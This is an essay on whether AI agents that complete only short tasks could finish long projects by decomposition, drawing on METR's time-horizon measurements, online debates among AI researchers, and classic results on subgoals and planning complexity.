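# Does splitting a long task into short ones still require long-horizon competence?

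## What it means to split a long task, and how task length is measured

Decomposition is the splitting of a task into subtasks whose results together complete the task. Construction companies and armies work this way, and so do many AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Decomposition matters for AI safety because AI systems complete short tasks more reliably than long ones, and evaluators use the length of task a system can complete as one gauge of what it could do on its own, including the harm it could cause. That gauge could underestimate a system that can only do short tasks, since it might still complete a long project if it receives the project in short pieces. The usual objection is that someone has to choose the pieces, keep track of the whole project and combine the results, and that this is itself a long task.

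### The work that splitting leaves over

Suppose a company runs its payroll on a program of several hundred thousand lines in an old programming language and wants to translate it into a modern one. One skilled engineer would need about two years. The company would rather split the work into pieces of a few hours each and give them to people or AI systems that see only their own piece.

Someone has to decide how to split the task. If each worker takes one file, and forty files rely on the same description of what an employee record contains, the workers may produce forty versions of that description. Splitting by function (tax, pensions, payslips) avoids this, but the pieces then differ greatly in size. The order of the work also matters, because nobody can properly test the payslips before the tax figures exist.

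The pieces also need interfaces, which specify what one subtask must hand to another and in what form. For example, the tax module could pass on amounts in whole pennies or in decimal fractions of a pound. Either works, as long as the worker on the payslip module expects the same format.

Whoever splits the task must also decide what to tell each worker. Suppose one line in the old code treats anyone hired on 29 February as hired on the 28th. A worker who translates the pension rules without knowing about that line will write a module that looks correct but pays a few people the wrong amount. Giving every worker the whole program doesn't solve this if the program is too long to read in the time available or, for a language model, too long to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

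The last part is integration, which means combining the results of subtasks and fixing the places where they don't fit. Every module may pass its own tests, but the monthly total may still be off by a penny because two modules round the same figure. Someone has to look at both modules together to find that error, and the fix may change an interface that ten finished pieces already depend on.

The planner chooses the subtasks, their order and what each must deliver, and an executor carries out one subtask. An engineer working alone fills both roles. A single language model can also fill both, with one copy listing the subtasks, others carrying them out and another merging the results. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and starts the further copies. A person who writes a scaffold with fixed stages (read the old module, write tests, translate,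 compare) has already done some of the planning, so it is easy to credit the model with a plan that came partly from its programmer.

### From human working time to a time horizon

Discussions of "long" and "short" tasks for AI mostly rely on a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

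To measure task length, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of a suite of 170 tasks. Picking out which of four files is a shell script took three seconds. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, took 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human time.

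An AI agent, meaning a model plus a scaffold, then attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results. METR gave the formula again in a later technical note, and in a slightly rearranged form it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit finds the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each AI. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. For an AI with h at four hours and β at 1, the curve gives 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. That slope is realistic, if slightly steep: Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at 50%.

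On the same curve, splitting a task at first seems to make success less likely. The AI just described has a one in three chance of completing an eight-hour task. If the task is split into two four-hour halves, both of which must work, the chance drops to one in four. With eight one-hour pieces it is about one in six. This arithmetic assumes that the pieces fail independently, that each is as hard as an ordinary task of its length, and that nobody checks the work along the way. The last assumption matters most. If someone can recognise a failed hour of work and have it redone, the failure wastes an hour instead of a day, and splitting starts to help.

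Repeated attempts don't always help, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. If the executor always fails on a piece, the planner has to notice this and either split the piece differently or assign it to a different executor.

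One of the paper's main authors, in a note for METR nine months later, described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can run unattended for four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the method also allows for an agent that runs for a week and achieves little.

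METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could finish in two hours without the background knowledge of a regular team member. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Every executor in the payroll project is also a newcomer, so a careless split could multiply the total labour several times. The planner would add much of its value by telling each worker the few things that save a day of searching.

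METR also does not count a batch of independent short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical multi-hour task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The longer tasks in the suite therefore do not split trivially, but a thoughtful planner can split some tasks that meet this condition, such as the payroll rewrite. For this reason, some writers prefer a decomposed time horizon, based on how short the stints could be if a relay of replaceable people did the work.

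### Where the figures stand

In the 2025 paper, the longest horizon was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026 the longest was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By that spring, the suite's tasks were nearly too short to measure the strongest models. None was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The Newsroom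 America article gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its older suite that is public, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7. An estimate of 12 hours is best read as between one and three working days.

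Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose much as METR's model assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This suggests that a planner could make five-hour pieces much easier for the executor by cutting them to half an hour, but that cutting them further, to three minutes, would help little and add many interfaces. The inference is loose because Fithian's short tasks were not pieces of longer ones.

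### How long a horizon the planner needs

The claim that splitting "requires long-horizon competence" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

On the strictest reading, the planner's time horizon must match the length of the project. The rewrite would take one engineer two years, or about 4,000 hours. Reaching that from the 12-hour horizon of March 2026 would take a little over eight doublings, or about 34 months if horizons double every four months. Splitting the rewrite would not make it possible any sooner, because an AI with a long enough horizon to plan it would also have a long enough horizon to do it whole.

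A weaker claim is that the planner needs only a longer horizon than the executors. A planner that can handle a week of work could direct executors that can handle an hour. For a two-year project, the company would add layers, with one planner dividing the rewrite into month-sized parts and others dividing those. Much then depends on whether the company can keep adding layers indefinitely. The top planner would work from summaries, and summaries leave out details like the double rounding in the payroll program.

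Splitting may also be a skill with no particular length. An experienced engineer might plan the payroll rewrite in an afternoon, using a sense of which parts of such programs depend on each other. If so, a horizon measured on coding tasks would be weak evidence that a model can or can't plan. Horizons already differ between kinds of work. In the METR note, they are 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight than for software. There are hints that planning could lag behind coding too. Newsroom America describes a test in METR's November update in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation differs from dividing up a project, but both require judgement whose quality becomes clear only later.

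Part of the confusion is that "horizon" can mean either the time a planner spends or the time until its mistakes come to light. The plan for the payroll program took an afternoon to make, but its mistakes may take two years to appear. METR's tasks do not separate the two meanings. The METR note asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do that person's job with no manager at all. It says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved repeated interaction with a human. A manager who gives regular feedback does some of the planner's work.

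Experiments could distinguish the three claims. If the planner's horizon must match the length of the project, plans should get worse as projects get longer, even when the pieces stay the same size. If the planner's horizon only has to exceed the executor's, project length should matter little once the gap between the two is wide enough. If splitting is a separate skill, some models with long horizons on code will plan worse than some with short ones.

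## The argument that splitting needs a long-horizon planner, and the replies to it

The case against splitting has a few steps. Let T be the length, in hours, of the longest task that an AI completes reliably.

1. The AI reliably completes tasks of up to T hours and rarely completes much longer ones.
2. A long project consists of pieces of T hours or less, plus planning and integration.
3. In a long project, planning and integration are themselves much longer than T hours.
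4. So the AI can't complete the project, even in pieces.

The argument depends most on premise 3, whose defenders point to the information that passes between subtasks. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, grants that a list of tasks is a useful way to think about a project. But he argues that information crosses the boundaries between tasks, and that a programmer who finishes a subtask has produced more than code. In the payroll rewrite, the engineer on the tax module might discover that the old program stores dates in two formats. The engineer on pensions needs to know that, and no planner could have put it in the instructions, because nobody knew it yet. If engineers keep making discoveries like this, planning continues until the work is finished.

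### Pieces long enough to hand over

In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, a reader disputed premise 3. The reader couldn't picture an AI that handles eight-hour tasks but nothing longer. Once AIs can handle tasks of some length T, the reader argued, an orchestrator (a planner that directs other workers) should be able to cut a project of any length into T-hour chunks. The system's time horizon would then "go vertical" on well-specified tasks, except those that need a lot of computing power. The reader tentatively guessed that eight hours would be enough for most tasks, and also asked what a human would do to "unblock" a week-long problem that an AI could not get through. Colleagues do sometimes get a stuck project moving again in an afternoon, which suggests that the hard part of a long problem can be short.

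This can't hold for every task length T. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, pointed out in 2025 that an AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't run the whole economy, even though people can in principle split any large task into tiny ones. Splitting work that finely makes each piece depend on a great deal of context, and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a good or bad result. Epoch uses email to show how a short task can depend on context. Most emails take well under an hour to write, but the answer to a job enquiry depends on whether the recipient wants the job, and a follow-up on a project may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded.

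Ajeya Cotra of METR suggests that eight hours differs from one second because work becomes easier to split as it gets longer (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence blog, 2026). An hour of debugging is hard to split because the right next step depends on everything that came before it. A simple browser game takes a day to write and splits a little better, though the rules of the game depend on how the graphics work. A team can split a month of work by writing a design document and dividing the job into tickets, and people nearly always split projects of several person-years. Cotra doubts that many tasks are a year long in the sense that fixing a simple bug is an hour long, although a mathematician stuck on one conjecture for a year might be an exception.

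In the extreme version of Cotra's idea, agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, other agents would carry out the pieces, and good records would mean that no agent had to keep the whole project in mind. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that tickets don't include, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for a team to work without that sense might take two months.

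That puts a number on premise 3. Two months is about 330 hours, four times what an 80-hour agent can manage. But a 330-hour planning job is also a project, and someone could try to split it too. Suppose that planning always takes a third as long as the work it is for. A project of 1,000 hours then needs 333 hours of planning, which needs 111 hours of planning, which needs 37, which the agent can manage. The extra layers raise total labour by only about half. If planning takes nine-tenths as long as the work, the splitting still ends, but it takes 24 layers and about nine times the labour.

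Length alone is therefore not enough to get from premise 3 to the conclusion. Defenders of the premise must also hold that planning is harder to split than other work. They have a decent case, since much of planning is deciding how parts fit together. A company that divides the planning among ten people still needs someone to check that the ten partial plans agree, and the arithmetic above doesn't count that check. However, Cotra notes that AI agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than any human team would tolerate.

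### A relay of people who each work T hours

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that agents had done months' worth of software engineering ("SWE") where the results were easy to check. A commenter on the LessWrong copy questioned whether this meant a horizon of months, and proposed measuring a task instead by how many hours each person would need to work on it if any number of people could take part.

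The commenter thought that people with a few days each could write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one if the tests were already written, even if the project would take one person many months. A newcomer could pick one failing test, run the old program to see the right behaviour, write the missing code, and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. A crowd could also search for security holes, since people can look in different places and then concentrate on the best leads. The commenter expected such a crowd to make a huge number of mistakes wherever the tests didn't cover the behaviour, and to write code that is hard to maintain, and saw roughly the same faults in software that AIs had reimplemented. If the resemblance is real, the AIs succeeded as a crowd of newcomers would, without the understanding of the whole program that one engineer would build up over a year.

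For projects like these, the relay undermines premise 2 because little separate planning remains. The list of failing tests replaces the plan, and rerunning the tests replaces most of the integration. The long planning happened earlier, when people designed the original program and wrote the tests.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but he wanted to limit the labour. He was considering AI runs that cost between 1% and 100% of what the human work would cost, and he thought the supply of people in the comparison should also be limited. Under his definition, an AI has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before being replaced, with total labour capped at about 100 times what the task would normally require.

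Without a cap on total hours, luck could replace skill on any task whose result can be checked. Millions of people could each spend ten minutes typing a guess at a repair, and tests would identify one that worked. Nearly every checkable task would then count as a ten-minute task. Under the cap, a 1,000-hour project gets at most 100,000 hours, or 2,500 forty-hour weeks. It would need only 25 weeks if nobody lost any time, so the cap leaves ample time to read notes and redo failed work, but not enough for blind guessing.

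A simple model shows what the measure picks up. Suppose that each newcomer needs r hours to catch up, so that a stint of T hours yields T − r hours of progress. The relay then needs

T / (T − r)

times the normal labour. If catching up takes 20 hours, forty-hour stints double the labour and 24-hour stints multiply it by six. At about 20 hours and 12 minutes the factor reaches 100, and with stints under 20 hours the relay never gets anywhere. So the shortest workable stint is barely longer than the time it takes to catch up, and raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 would hardly change it. Real projects are less tidy. Newcomers make mistakes that others have to undo, and r tends to grow with the project unless somebody keeps the notes short.

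By this measure, the original argument holds for some projects and fails for others. The commenter put the agents' horizon on those large software tasks at perhaps a few days or a week, and expected less impressive results on work that is hard to delegate to people who know little about it. Greenblatt also found a few days plausible, but thought that an AI with a decomposed horizon of a week could speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. An AI with the decomposed horizon can take on any project that a relay of people, each working for a week, could finish, including projects that last far longer than a week.

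He also thought that the comparison with people might soon be misleading. AIs could become unusually good at leaving notes for other copies and at picking up a project from little context, and he judged them already far better than people at understanding a complicated situation from a reasonably clear written account. In the model above, that means a much smaller r. The commenter accepted that short horizons could have large effects, but thought they implied a different kind of AI, one that speeds up easily split work the most and learns less on the job, with people closely involved until later in the process.

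### Knowing which information to keep

Greenblatt's judgement about how well AIs absorb a project holds only if somebody has written the situation down. A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, a sceptical 2025 forecast of AI progress, described long tasks that one worker can hand over to another. If Alice is fired partway through, Bob, a capable stranger, can carry on smoothly after a short talk with her and a look at her notes. The commenter expected future models to manage such tasks, but to struggle where a worker builds up a lot of interlocking knowledge that exists nowhere else, such as the odd constraints and dependencies of one company's software. People absorb this knowledge slowly at first, but they keep getting better at it over weeks and months.

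Ruthenis asked how many real long tasks are as clean as Alice's. He added that even when a task is clean, the person doing it doesn't necessarily know that, and must decide at each step what to keep and what to throw away. A worker halfway through has only a partial view, so they can't reduce it to the simple chain of handovers that someone who already understands the whole task may see.

In the payroll rewrite, a worker in the first month finds the line about employees hired on 29 February. A program of that size may contain thousands of such oddities. Notes on all of them would be nearly as long as the program, and notes on only those that seem important might leave out one that somebody needs for the pension module in month fourteen. The worker could be excellent at every piece and still write poor notes, because the value of a note depends on pieces that nobody has started.

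This objection supports premise 3 even if planning doesn't take many hours. Choosing what to write down might take ten minutes at the end of each stint, but choosing well requires some sense of what the project will need a year later, and competence on eight-hour tasks doesn't guarantee that foresight.

The argument has less force where the next worker can go back to the source. If the old payroll program is still on the server, the person working on pensions can search it for date rules, and a missing note delays the work by an afternoon. Lasting damage comes from losing information that was recorded nowhere else: why the team rejected an obvious design, which repair someone tried for three days and abandoned, what the head of payroll said on the phone. A scaffold that stores every attempt and conversation would preserve much of this, although a later worker would have to find the relevant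 record among thousands. Another participant in the discussion thought skill at tag-team tasks alone might speed up AI research significantly, so even if Ruthenis is right about most long projects, the remaining ones could matter a great deal.

### One piece that will not split

In 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more sweeping objection to factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem through small, self-contained pieces of thinking by workers who do not see the whole. In the version he criticized, each person has only a short time to answer a question but can pass parts of it to others, who can do the same, through a tree of any size. Some researchers hoped to build safe and capable AI this way, with copies of a human-imitating system in place of the people.

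Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, such as production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable products, but he doubts that people can split problems in general. Making advanced AI safe would involve a great many subproblems, and the scheme would fail if there were even one that nobody could split. Even if each subproblem has a 99% chance of being splittable, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is 37% for a hundred subproblems and about one in 23,000 for a thousand.

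Splitting a long project is less demanding than the scheme that Wentworth criticised, in which a subproblem that needed a few hours of unbroken thought was already too long. If the executors can work for T hours, a piece causes trouble only when it is hard to split and takes longer than T. A company can give such a piece to a good engineer for a month and split the rest. An AI with no human help can't do this, so Wentworth's objection is strongest against the claim that an AI could finish every kind of long project alone.

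A commenter who had worked on hardware teams gave an example of a piece of work that is hard to split. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and someone has to know enough about both to see that. The commenter argued that the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced by a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

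Wentworth took much of his evidence from ordinary business. He expects that a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer who knows contract law, will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. When someone objected that groups achieve things individuals can't, he agreed that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person does, but doubted that they can do it unless at least one of them does a very large chunk of the work. The objector then wondered whether large companies, almost by definition, work on problems that can be split, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire more people. If so, their successes are a biased sample of long projects.

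Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, questioned whether the failures of human organisations are good evidence about AI. Economic theories of why firms exist, and of why markets waste resources, depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the waste disappears from the models. Copies of one AI with the same goal would have no reason to hide their mistakes or compete for credit, so perhaps they could split work that companies can't.

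Wentworth answered that assigning credit, or working out whose contribution produced a result, is hard even among people who share a goal. Economists usually treat it as a matter of incentives, but he thinks information matters at least as much. A price lets people allocate a resource efficiently without knowing everyone else's business, which would be useful even if they all wanted the same thing. Most of the startups he had worked at, with around 20 people each, seemed to him basically aligned, yet they had many coordination problems.

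A third participant said that early in the pandemic, his housemates spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then began charging one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They trusted each other to report honestly both before and after the change. The charge helped because it was hard to know how much an outing was worth to someone else. Integration raises the same kind of problem. The two people behind the payroll program's rounding error both want it fixed, but neither knows whose module should change.

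Dai replied that detailed, costly work need not be a serious obstacle in a scheme with unlimited free labour. He was also sceptical of the scheme, but he thought Wentworth was too confident and asked why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough. Wentworth answered that extra workers can make things worse. Some worker far down the tree ignores the question and sends up an urgent-sounding message about something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each layer passes it on, whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the most persuasive reach the top even though everyone involved means well.

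Greenblatt's cap matters for real AI projects. If labour is limited to 100 times the normal amount, the hours spent tracing errors count towards that limit, so Dai can't ignore them. But Wentworth's examples show only that splitting makes work less efficient, and he needs something closer to an impossibility. The startups in his examples presumably shipped products despite their coordination problems. Wentworth also conceded that AI has one advantage. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while the developer of a single model can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. He said, though, that if the whole case for splitting was going to rest on this advantage, people should be testing it.

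### What would count for and against each side

Both sides expect splitting to succeed on projects with ready-made tests, so more successes there would do little to settle the dispute. Better evidence would come from projects where a piece is hard to check until the rest exists.

On such a project, a researcher could compare one worker who stays throughout with a relay of equally skilled newcomers who have good notes and plenty of extra time. If the relay did nearly as well, that would be evidence against premise 3, at least for that kind of project. If it failed, the researcher would need to find out why. If Ruthenis's objection is right, the missing fact will often be one that an earlier worker knew and left out of the notes. If the fact was in the notes and the newcomer misused it, the executor was at fault, and a better planner wouldn't have helped.

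The prediction that horizons will "go vertical" needs a different kind of evidence. Cotra describes a colleague's proposal to measure a task by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. The two have been very similar in METR's suite so far because the tasks are short. They could diverge rapidly on longer projects, and if team time is the better guide to difficulty, AI horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially. Such growth would be weak evidence by itself, though. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* lists another common argument for expecting it, that difficulty rises much more between short tasks than between long ones. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to run the same model on the same projects with and without a planner. If the planner didn't help on projects above some length, even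 with executors that handle 80-hour pieces, that would count against the Redwood reader.

Researchers could also use copies of a single model to test Dai's answer to Wentworth, provided that the copies share a goal. If the copies write persuasive but wrong reports and misplace blame about as often as people in a company do, conflicting interests are not the main cause of these problems.

The most direct test of a relay would use people, but under Greenblatt's cap, a single 1,000-hour project could take 2,500 weeks of skilled work. Any practical experiment would have to use much smaller problems and much shorter stints.

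## What theory says about finding good subtasks

The difficulty of finding good subtasks is partly a mathematical question, and some of the answers predate language models by decades. In several problems that theorists have fully analyzed, good subtasks would save an enormous amount of work, but finding them can take as much work as doing the whole task.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) argues for building things in pieces, using the example of two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker must put down his work, and anything unfinished falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes subassemblies of ten parts that hold together on their own, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 assemblies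 per watch.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call while either man is adding a part. Tempus then gets through a whole watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora gets through an assembly of ten with probability 0.99^10, about 90%. On average, the number of parts a watchmaker must add before n in a row go undisturbed is

(0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01

Tempus, with n at 1,000, needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly, so about 1,170 for all 111. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long per watch. Simon's rougher arithmetic gave a factor of 4,000.

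A crude split would have captured most of the gain. If Hora had built ten blocks of 100 parts and then joined them, he would have needed about 1,740 additions, roughly 50% more than with the finer split but still less than 1/1,300 of what Tempus needed.

All this assumes that the pieces hold together. Hora's do because he designed the watch that way. If he had to build Tempus's watch, grouping the parts in tens wouldn't help, since each group would fall apart when he put it down. So far, the parable supports the view that splitting needs a capable planner, because the saving comes from a design by someone who understood the whole watch.

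Simon replied that his theory assumes no purpose or designer. Parts can come together at random, and the combinations that happen to be stable last long enough to become material for larger ones. He thought problem solving works in a similar way, except that partial solutions are kept because they show recognisable progress, not because they are stable. His example was a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Trying combinations blindly takes 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar without a plan can open it in about 500 attempts.

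The reply is stronger for evolution than for a project with a fixed goal. Natural selection can keep whatever turns out to be stable, but the company in the payroll example wants one particular program. Short-sighted workers can reach a fixed goal like that if they can tell which pieces work, for example from a ready-made set of tests. Simon named previous experience as the other thing that reduces trial and error, because people first try whatever solved a similar problem.

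### Systems that almost come apart

Simon also described the kind of system that splits well, which he called nearly decomposable. Interactions in such a system are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, almost regardless of its neighbours, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, an observer needs only one thermometer per room.

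Having to work from summaries is less of a worry for a top planner when the project is nearly decomposable. The planner then loses little by ignoring the details within each subtask, just as one temperature reading per room summarizes a building well without a reading for every cubicle. But weak interactions between subtasks still add up over time, like the rounding error in the payroll program.

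Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature, partly because systems with stable parts have time to evolve. He also acknowledged that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure.

In such systems, changes happen faster within a part than between parts. Simon mentioned the common belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they sit in an organisation. He offered no data for it, but his theory suggests a reason: whoever manages the links between departments deals with the slower changes. This fits the claim that a planner needs a longer horizon than the executors, at least if "horizon" means how long mistakes take to show.

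### Subgoals that undo each other

Even when a task has natural parts, finishing one can block another. Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them on the table, and the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. The obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C", but whichever the solver completes first has to be undone to complete the other. If the solver moves C aside and puts A on B, it has to take A off again before B can go onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, A is at the bottom of the pile, and the solver has to take B off C to free A.

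Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if a solver can reach them in some order without undoing any. The two block subgoals fail this test. Korf noted that the problem is the choice of subgoals, not the task. If "C on the table" is added as the first subgoal, the solver can put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Finding this extra subgoal takes only a moment's thought, but it requires looking at the whole tower.

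Rubik's Cube has no such easy fix. All the published solutions that Korf knew of temporarily break up parts of the cube that are already right. He also checked whether partial success at least means the solution is closer. For the smaller 2×2×2 cube, he computed the distance from each of the 3.7 million positions to the solution, which averaged 8.76 moves and was at most 11. He then tested four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of small cubes in the right place. None correlated positively with being closer to the solution, and the positions that scored best were further from it than average, so a solver guided by these measures would have gone the wrong way.

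Rubik's Cube does technically have serializable subgoals. A solver can repeat the subgoal "get one move closer to the solution" until the cube is solved. But Korf knew no way to tell which moves bring the cube closer except by brute-force search or a table of every position. So a planner may be unable to find good subtasks even when they exist.

Korf's own method was to store sequences of moves, called macros. A macro may disturb finished parts of the cube along the way, but it restores them by the end and puts one more piece in place. For the standard 3×3×3 cube, which has about 4 × 10^19 positions, 238 macros of at most 14 moves are enough. With these stored in a table, a program can solve any scramble without searching, in about 86 moves on average. The executor's horizon can be very short because another program has already found the macros, in a single search outward from the solved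 cube. That search took a lot of computation but required no sense of how a long project unfolds. It also required exact rules and a perfect simulation of every move, which a company rewriting its payroll system doesn't have.

### What a good midpoint is worth

A procedure from the proof of Savitch's theorem, a 1970 result in the theory of computation, shows how much a planner saves. Suppose one-way roads join 1,024 places, and a group of workers wants to know whether a route of at most 1,024 steps leads from one place to another. Each worker can check only whether a road runs directly between two given places.

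A planner can help by naming a place halfway along the route. This splits the question into two, each about a route of at most 512 steps. After ten rounds of halving, every question is about a single step, which a worker can answer. If the planner always names a correct midpoint, the group needs 1,024 checks.

Without a planner, the group can still try every place as the midpoint, at every level. Each level then multiplies the work by up to 2 × 1,024, so the total could reach

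(2 × 1,024)^10 = 2^110

or about 10^33 checks. At a billion checks per second, that would take about 40 million billion years. The group needs hardly any memory, though. At each of the ten levels it records only the two places it is trying to connect, the midpoint it is currently trying, and the number of steps allowed, which comes to a few hundred bits altogether. Workers who can see one step ahead and remember almost nothing can therefore find the route in principle, at a ruinous cost in time.

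A decent planner is nearly as useful as a perfect one. If the planner can narrow each midpoint down to m candidates, one of them correct, the group needs at most (2m)^10 checks, which is about a million for two candidates and a billion for four. The number grows this quickly because the group discovers a bad midpoint at the top only after all the work beneath it has failed.

A shared notebook works just as well on this map. The workers start from the first place, write down every place they can reach in one step, then every place they can reach from those, and never examine the same place twice. This takes at most about a million checks and no planning. But the method works only if the map is small enough to write down. A project with 100 independent yes-or-no design choices has about 10^30 possible states, which is too many to record. Records help most when someone already knows which few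 states are worth recording.

### How hard it is to choose subtasks

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies how to choose options, which are shortcuts for a planning program. An option is a ready-made stretch of behaviour, such as "walk to the door", with rules for where it can start, what to do, and when to stop. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a thesis that restates the paper's result, connects options with discovering useful subgoals and planning efficiently over long horizons.

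The planning program in the study was value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps through every situation in a task, updating its estimate of how good each one is. In a simple maze, each sweep carries information about the goal one step further, and an option can carry it several steps at once. The researchers looked for the smallest set of options that lets the program finish within a given number of sweeps, and for the set of a given size that saves the most sweeps. Both problems are NP-hard, even for tasks with no randomness, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

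The proof uses one of these problems, set cover. Suppose a company needs five skills, each applicant has some of them, and the company wants to hire the fewest applicants who together have all five. Jinnai and colleagues turn any such problem into a map. Each skill is a place three steps from the goal, and roads lead from it through the applicants who have that skill. An option that jumps from an applicant straight to the goal brings all of that applicant's skills within two steps. Finding the fewest options that put every place within two steps is then the same as finding the fewest applicants to hire.

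Accepting a good set of subtasks instead of the best one makes the problem only partly easier. When each action has a predictable result, the researchers' algorithm finds a set that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. When results depend on chance, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a set much better than one that includes every candidate. The researchers recommend their algorithms only for judging other methods, because running them takes more computation than solving the original task.

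Choosing the order of subgoals is hard too. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, say that B should reasonably come before A if, once A is done and B is not, every way of reaching B requires temporarily undoing A. They proved that deciding this is at least as hard as planning itself. Their proof embeds an arbitrary planning problem between A and B, so determining whether B is reachable after A also determines whether that problem has a solution. Bylander (1992), in *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability*, showed that it is just as hard in general to tell whether a problem has the structure that Korf's method relies on.

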